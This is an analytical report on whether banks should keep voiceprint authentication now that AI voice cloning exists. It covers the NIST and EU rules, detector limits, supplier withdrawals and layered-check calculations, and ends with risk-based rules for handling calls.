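| Rule | Who has to act | Does it bind intermediaries? | Would a fraudster comply? |
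|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on artificial voices | The caller | No | No |
| EU duty to mark generated audio | The supplier of the system | No, it only encourages them to keep the marks | Only if he uses a service that adds them |
| EU duty to disclose deepfakes | The professional user | No | No |
| India's 2026 amendments | Online intermediaries | Yes | No, but a platform may label what he posts |

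The EU marking duty is the most useful of these to a bank, because suppliers can comply without the fraudster's cooperation. It helps only if the mark survives the call and the bank has a detector that can read it.

Under the AI Act, the supplier of an AI voice agent must design it so that callers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. For phone calls, the European Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start and does not consider a tone sufficient by itself. Banks that use such agents shouldn't teach customers that a voice without this statement must be human, because a fraudster's software will leave it out.

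## Deciding how much a voice match should count

In July 2025 NIST banned voice comparison in its rules for access to government systems. Temoshok and colleagues write that it "SHALL NOT" be used, and list the ban as a change from the previous edition. Other organisations have since chosen to introduce voice comparison. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, a small US lender, announced in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that from the beginning of 2026 callers could prove their identity by voice instead of answering security questions.

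The credit union didn't break any rule, because NIST's guideline binds only US federal agencies, with an exception for national security systems. Banks, companies and foreign governments can follow it voluntarily, so most organisations that use voiceprints have to decide for themselves how much a voice match should count.

### The case for retiring voice

Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for limiting the use of any biometric. As noted earlier, a false match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. A biometric comparison also yields only a probability, whereas a key is either right or wrong. Biometric traits aren't secret, because other people can often obtain them without consent, and few systems can cancel a stolen template and issue a new one.

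These reasons also apply to faces and fingerprints, which the guideline permits when used with a physical device. The passage that bans voice gives no separate reason. One likely reason is that an ordinary phone call can't meet the guideline's requirement for an authenticated sensor.

OpenAI had called for retiring voice authentication more than a year earlier. In March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine, a model that clones a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but held back the general release. *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes the company's recommendation to phase out voice checks for bank accounts and other sensitive information. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) lists this as one of four goals of the preview. OpenAI had good evidence of what its own model could do, but it may also have had a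 commercial motive, because a cloning tool is easier to sell once banks no longer rely on voices.

Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. He said that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing" and that "AI has fully defeated that" (Banker & Tradesman, *OpenAI Exec Warns of AI Voice Fraud Crisis in Banking*). He also warned that withholding OpenAI's technology would not protect banks, because somebody else would release something similar (Fortune, 2025).

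"Fully" is an exaggeration, since between 43% and 83% of clones passed in the laboratory test by Hong and colleagues, depending on the cloning system. But a check that stops only half of attempts is a poor basis for giving a caller access to an account, because an attacker who fails to get into one customer's account can try another.

### The case for keeping it as one layer

Banks usually compare voiceprints with security questions, which offer weak protection. A criminal with a stolen database can answer questions about a million customers with almost no extra work per customer, but to clone their voices he needs a recording of each one. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, argues that fraudsters who trick customers over the phone threaten knowledge-based checks far more than biometric ones. A customer can read out a password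 in seconds, although the same call also gives the fraudster a recording of the customer's voice.

Security questions also shut out genuine customers. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealander, referred to as Georgia, who rang her bank in August 2025 about her statements. She couldn't answer the identity questions, lost access to online banking, and complained that the call had made her feel like a scammer.

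According to Malwarebytes, the bank that Vice tested in 2023 said that criminals preferred easier methods than cloning, and that voice ID had led to "a significant dip" in telephone banking fraud. Malwarebytes replied that the dip presumably came before AI tools were widely available. ValidSoft (2024), which sells voice authentication, rejected OpenAI's recommendation within weeks, arguing that withdrawing voice checks would be a retreat while the threat was growing. A growing threat is a reason to strengthen identity checks, but not in itself a reason to keep using voice for them.

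The most sympathetic argument for keeping voice checks is that some customers can't use an app. In *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, Shearman (2026) argues against voice as the primary proof of identity, but warns that restricting it would especially disrupt people who depend on it because of a disability or limited digital skills. She doesn't estimate how many people that is. Some of them could use a card reader, a security key or a call-back to a landline, none of which needs an app. Voiceprints also exclude some people. On its *Voice ID* page, Lloyds Bank advises customers who use a speech synthesiser not to enrol, because some of these machines share the same voice.

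Banks were still defending their voice systems in 2026, though usually in disputes about something other than cloning. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733*, a customer of first direct, which is part of HSBC UK, complained that the bank's voice system struggled with regional accents. The bank explained in confidence how its technology worked. The ombudsman rejected the complaint and said that a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". However, the BBC reporter's twin got into an HSBC account in 2017 by imitating the reporter's voice. The decision is useful evidence of what a British ombudsman considers fair to customers, but not of whether the system is secure.

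Halifax took a more modest position a few months later, in a case where it had refused to enrol a customer in voice recognition and pointed him to other security measures. In *DRN-6253088*, the Financial Ombudsman Service accepted this, noting that voice recognition doesn't suit every customer. In May 2026, NatWest changed its legal basis for processing biometric data from customers' consent to its own "legitimate interests", according to Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users*. The bank said the technology would work as before, which suggests it has no immediate plan to drop it.

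### Layers on paper and in practice

American bankers mostly defend biometrics when combined with other checks. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Adam Gill of Stearns Bank favours adding factors over abandoning biometrics. His bank combines biometric login with other factors and checks for warning signs such as a change of device. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, says in the same article that each additional factor makes fraud harder.

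That is true only if the caller has to pass every check. Many banks instead introduced voice to replace an older check. The Irish bank AIB tells customers in *What is Voice ID?* that the spoken phrase "will do the job that security questions did in the past". Lloyds says enrolled customers won't need to remember extra security information, but a caller who fails its voice check can still get through by answering questions. The voice check therefore gives fraudsters a second way in, because they can clone the customer's voice instead of learning the answers.

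"We use voice as one layer" can mean that a voice match is required in addition to other checks or that it can replace them. A reviewer should therefore list every combination of answers, devices and voice that gives access to an account.

### What a match is worth

How strongly a match supports a caller's claim depends on how many impostors use clones. Let *G* be the share of genuine callers whom the system accepts, *B* the bypass rate, *F* the false match rate, and *c* the share of impostors who use a clone. Then

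$$\text{odds after a match}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{G}{cB+(1-c)F}$$

where the odds are those that the caller is genuine. Suppose the system accepts 95% of genuine callers, 56% of clones and 0.01% of ordinary impostors.

| Impostors who use a clone | A match multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| None | 9,500 |
| 1% | about 170 |
| 10% | about 17 |
| Half | 3.4 |
| All | 1.7 |

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which row of this table describes a bank's situation. The bankers' experience comes mostly from years when almost no impostors used clones, so a match was excellent evidence. Altman described a future in which the bottom row applies.

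Nobody has published a reliable current figure for *c*. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, write that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024. They work for a company that sells fraud detection, and they don't give a source or the number of attacks. If there were only a handful of attacks before the rise, clones could still be a small minority.

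The share also depends on what the bank does. If a voice match alone gives access to an account, fraudsters have good reason to start cloning voices, so the bank can't assume that last year's share will stay the same. They have less reason if the bank also requires a registered device.

Cloning weakens a mismatch as evidence less than it weakens a match. With the same figures, the system rejects 5% of genuine callers, 44% of clones and nearly all ordinary impostors. A mismatch therefore multiplies the odds that the caller is an impostor by about 9 if every impostor uses a clone, and by about 20 if none does. Genuine callers vastly outnumber impostors, so most mismatches will still come from genuine callers, but each is a good reason for one more check. A bank that no longer accepts a match as proof can therefore still use voiceprints to flag suspicious calls.

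### Why suppliers left and others arrived

Supporters of retiring voice matching sometimes point to the large technology companies that have stopped selling voiceprint systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched Voice ID for call centres in 2021, closed it to new customers in May 2025 and ended support on 20 May 2026. Google removed all references to its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025, according to Mitchell.

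Neither withdrawal shows that the company had judged voice authentication unsafe. The end-of-support notice in AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives no reason. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that AWS directed customers to Pindrop, which also authenticates callers by voice, and that customers could transfer their existing voiceprints. AWS is unlikely to have recommended a competing voice product if it thought the whole approach had failed.

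Outside consultants offer mainly commercial explanations. Simon Marchand told Biometric Update that Amazon had invested too little in a technology it lacked the expertise to develop. Matt Smallman told Mitchell that Amazon and Google had sold "good enough" products very cheaply, without the customisation, fraud watchlists or synthetic-speech detection that the largest banks needed. AWS's documentation describes a watchlist and a detector, so his criticism may concern their quality. Mitchell adds that the market is small and that successful systems need extensive hands-on help from the supplier, which doesn't suit a company selling standard software.

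Smallman's one security reason was that, as synthetic speech became harder to detect, a break-in would have done more damage to the supplier's reputation, which made leaving easier. In his account, cloning contributed to the decision, but the products were already weak. These are outsiders' opinions, and neither company has confirmed them.

Microsoft's record is the most confusing. It bought Nuance in 2022, when, by Mitchell's account, Nuance had 80% to 90% of the market. Smallman said in August 2025 that Nuance's Gatekeeper product hadn't officially been on sale since July 2024, although companies were still buying it. He was 95% sure that within five years it would be gone or look very different. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replying to Karyna (2025), said Microsoft also planned to retire Azure Speaker Recognition, a separate tool for software developers, on 30 September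 2025.

In August 2026, Microsoft announced voice biometrics for Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its call-centre software, in two notices, both titled *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026). The first, dated 12 August, gives 15 September as the date of general release. The second, dated 13 August, gives 31 August as the date of public preview. The dates are compatible if Microsoft planned a preview of about two weeks before the full release, but neither notice mentions the other stage. Both notices describe plans, so a buyer should confirm with Microsoft which version is available and what support comes with it.

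Both notices describe one-time passwords and security questions as optional additions, so a bank could use the voice match as one of several factors or rely on it alone. Neither notice gives a bypass rate, so Amazon's departure and Microsoft's return are equally weak evidence about whether voice checks are safe.

Demand has also continued. Bank of Ireland announced in May 2024, two months after OpenAI's recommendation, that it would introduce voice biometrics. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* quotes the bank's head of retail banking as saying that callers wanted "speed, expertise and security". Pindrop has passed $100 million in revenue.

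If a bank keeps using voice checks, its contract with the supplier should say who can move or delete the voiceprints, because the supplier may leave with a year's notice. A bank that changes supplier also has to measure its bypass rate again.

AWS's service scored calls for recordings and synthetic speech only if the customer had switched on fraud detection, so a company that had enabled only speaker authentication received no such score. The detector also needed ten seconds of audio. NICE's *Voice Biometrics for Live Agents*, which covers another supplier's call-centre software, says that a voice biometric service can recognise a caller from 0.5 to 3 seconds of speech. A system that quick might accept a clone before a detector has enough audio to judge it.

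### Can any detector last?

Voice is worth keeping as one layer of an identity check only if a detector can stop many of the clones that match the voiceprint. Mortensen expects fraudsters to keep up with each improvement that suppliers make. A more pessimistic argument is that detection must eventually fail altogether, because synthetic speech will become indistinguishable from real speech.

Sadasivan and colleagues gave this argument a mathematical form in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They wrote about text, but the calculation doesn't depend on what the detector examines. It starts from the total variation distance, TV, which measures how far two kinds of material differ:

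$$\text{TV}=\max_{A}\,\bigl|P_{\text{synthetic}}(A)-P_{\text{real}}(A)\bigr|$$

Here *A* is any set of recordings that a detector might flag. TV is the largest gap, over all such sets, between the share of synthetic speech that falls in *A* and the share of real speech that does. It is 1 if the two kinds of speech never overlap and 0 if they are statistically identical.

A detector flags some set of recordings, so the share of synthetic speech it catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV. A detector with a false alarm rate *f* therefore catches at most *f* + TV, and never more than 100%. Averaging that ceiling over every false alarm rate from 0 to 1 gives

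$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^1\min(f+\text{TV},\,1)\,df=\frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random synthetic recording as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most synthetic speech a detector can catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
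| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

The last column matters more to a bank. At a TV of 0.5, even the best possible detector would miss about half of all clones at a usable threshold, although its AUROC of 0.875 might look respectable.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that detection fails if TV approaches zero. Whether TV will approach zero depends on how speech generators develop, and measurements so far suggest that it is not yet close. In the simulated bank calls described earlier, Delgado and colleagues' detector caught 76.3% of fakes played through a loudspeaker, with 1% false alarms. The difference between those rates puts TV at about 0.75 or higher for the fakes and phone lines in that test. Hong and colleagues' detector had an error rate of about 25% on newer generators, which implies a TV of at least about 0.5. Both figures are minimums, since a better detector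 might have found differences that these missed.

Telephone lines favour the attacker because their compression and filtering can remove differences between real and synthetic speech. This processing can't increase the statistical distance between the two, because it treats both in the same way. An attacker can also pick whichever generator leaves the fewest traces.

More speech makes it easier for the defender to detect a synthetic voice. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of short stretches of synthetic speech and 45% of short stretches of real speech. For a single stretch, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 and AUROC can't exceed 0.595. If the stretches were independent, 25 of them would raise TV to about 0.39 and the maximum AUROC to about 0.81. With 100 stretches, TV would be about 0.68 and the maximum AUROC about 0.95.

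Longer speech makes a cloned voice easier to detect, but real calls would gain less than if each part of the call gave independent evidence, because one generator produces all the cloned speech and its flaws tend to recur together. Extra length doesn't help if cloned and real speech are identical. A bank can still keep the advantage of longer speech by continuing to analyse the conversation, and would lose most of it by checking only a four-word passphrase.

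A bank can check a caller's identity without relying on their voice. A registered phone or security key can answer a fresh challenge with a cryptographic signature. Someone without the key has practically no chance of producing the right answer, however good their voice clone is. An attacker can still steal the device, persuade a phone company to move the customer's number, or trick the customer into approving a request, but the bank can work on each of those weaknesses without having to keep up with improvements in voice cloning.

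A bank should plan for its detector to become less reliable over time. It can retest the detector against new voice generators every few months and decide in advance what miss rate would make it stop relying on the result. As long as no important request depends on the detector alone, whether detection will eventually fail altogether makes little difference to what the bank should decide today.

### A layered example

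Suppose a caller must pass a voiceprint check, a synthetic-speech detector and a possession factor, meaning evidence that he holds the customer's registered device. A clone passes the voiceprint 56% of the time. The detector misses 25% of clones. One per cent of attackers defeat the possession factor, a figure assumed here for illustration. If the three results are independent, the share of attacks that succeed is

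$$0.56\times0.25\times0.01=0.0014$$

or 0.14%. With the possession factor alone it would be 1%. In 10,000 attacks, the two voice checks cut the number of successes from 100 to 14.

The voice checks alone would let through 14%, or 1,400 of the 10,000 attacks, so most of the protection comes from the device. The 25% miss rate is reasonable only for a well-trained detector, like the one Delgado and colleagues tested. If a usable threshold made the detector miss 75% of clones, 0.42% of attacks would succeed.

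Treating the two voice checks as independent is also optimistic, because they may miss the same clones. If every clone that the detector misses also passes the voiceprint check, the attacker's success rate rises from 0.14% to 0.25%.

The overlap between the voice and the device is more serious. FF News reports that Santander launched Voice ID together with a service called Phone ID. Vahl got past this combination with her own phone and a cloned voice. A stranger would seldom have both the phone and a recording, but a partner or relative may. Suppose some of the attackers who defeat the possession factor always pass both voice checks, while the others pass both 14% of the time.

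| Attackers with the device who always pass the voice checks | Share of all attacks that succeed | Successes in 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 14 |
| A quarter | 0.36% | about 36 |
| Half | 0.57% | 57 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

In the bottom row, the voice checks add no protection. Retries also weaken them. If an attacker with the device can make three independent attempts at the voice checks, 0.36% of attacks succeed even without this overlap.

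The worst mistake is to accept either form of proof. If the caller can get in with the device *or* with a voice that passes both checks, and the results are independent, the success rate is

$$1-(1-0.01)(1-0.14)\approx0.149$$

or about 15%. The same voice system that reduced successful attacks from 1% to 0.14% as an extra requirement raises them to 15% as an alternative.

### What the extra layer costs

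An additional check also turns away some genuine callers. If the voiceprint check rejects 5% of them and the detector flags 1%, about 6% will fail at least one and need another way to prove who they are.

To compare this with the benefit, a bank needs to estimate how much fraud it faces. Goldstein and Sattar cite data suggesting that about one banking call in 750 looks fraudulent, or 133 in 100,000. Not all of those will be fraud, so suppose that 100 of them are and that ten of the 100 use clones. The possession factor alone would let through one of the 100 on average. Adding the voice checks would stop nearly all of the remaining risk, mainly because they almost always catch the 90 impostors who don't use a clone. The bank would prevent about one fraud for every 6,000 genuine callers it inconvenienced.

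That is a poor trade-off for an account enquiry, but it improves if the bank checks voices only when a caller asks for something risky. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 calls involve such requests, including 80 of the 100 fraudulent calls. The bank would then inconvenience about 145 genuine callers for each fraud it prevented, which could be well worth it if the typical loss were thousands of pounds.

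Voice checks add more when the possession factor is weaker. If attackers defeated the possession factor 10% of the time, voice checks would prevent ten times as many frauds without inconveniencing genuine callers any more. A bank in that position should first ask whether the money for voice checks would buy a better possession factor.

### Rules for low-risk and high-risk requests

How much evidence a bank needs depends on how much harm a false acceptance would do and whether the bank can undo it. These rules follow from the figures above, and a bank should adjust them to its own losses and customers.

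| Request | What a voice match may do | What else to require |
|---|---|---|
| Block a card or report fraud | Suffice alone | Nothing, but treat unblocking as high-risk |
| Hear a balance or recent transactions | Replace a security question | A registered device, or a fact that a stolen database is unlikely to contain |
| Pay a small sum to an existing payee | Replace a security question | A registered device and a daily limit |
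| Add a payee or make a large payment | Nothing | Approval on a registered device, or a call-back |
| Change a phone number, reset a password or enrol a new voice | Nothing | A registered device or identification in person, and a notice to the old contact details |

Blocking a card needs little evidence because a delay can cost a genuine customer a lot, while a false report usually causes only inconvenience. A voice match alone shouldn't give a caller access to balances, because of the follow-up scams described earlier.

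For the last two rows, a match should never reduce the other evidence required, whether it comes from software or from an employee who recognises the caller's voice. A mismatch or a detector alarm can still prompt an additional check.

Approving a large payment with a code is less safe than having the customer's device show the payee and the amount and then sign the approval with its own key. Temoshok and colleagues don't count codes that a person types in as resistant to phishing, because an impostor can get the code from the customer and pass it on. A code read aloud has the same weakness. The bank also needs routes for people without smartphones, such as a card reader or a visit to a branch, and these should be as secure as the app because attackers will otherwise claim to have no smartphone.

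A bank that can't remove voice immediately could follow the rules NIST sets for codes sent over the telephone network. Temoshok and colleagues still allow these codes, but as a "restricted" method. Organisations that use them must offer an unrestricted alternative, tell users about the risks, include those risks in their own assessment, and plan how to stop using the codes. NIST bans voice outright, so these four steps wouldn't satisfy its guideline, but they would be better than telling customers that nobody else can use their voice to get in.

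The plan should name the event after which the bank will stop accepting a voice match as proof of identity. It might be a bypass rate above a set limit in the bank's own test, the first confirmed loss to a cloned voice, or the date by which every customer has another authentication factor. Managers should agree on the event before the test results arrive and give anyone a reason to argue for a more convenient limit.
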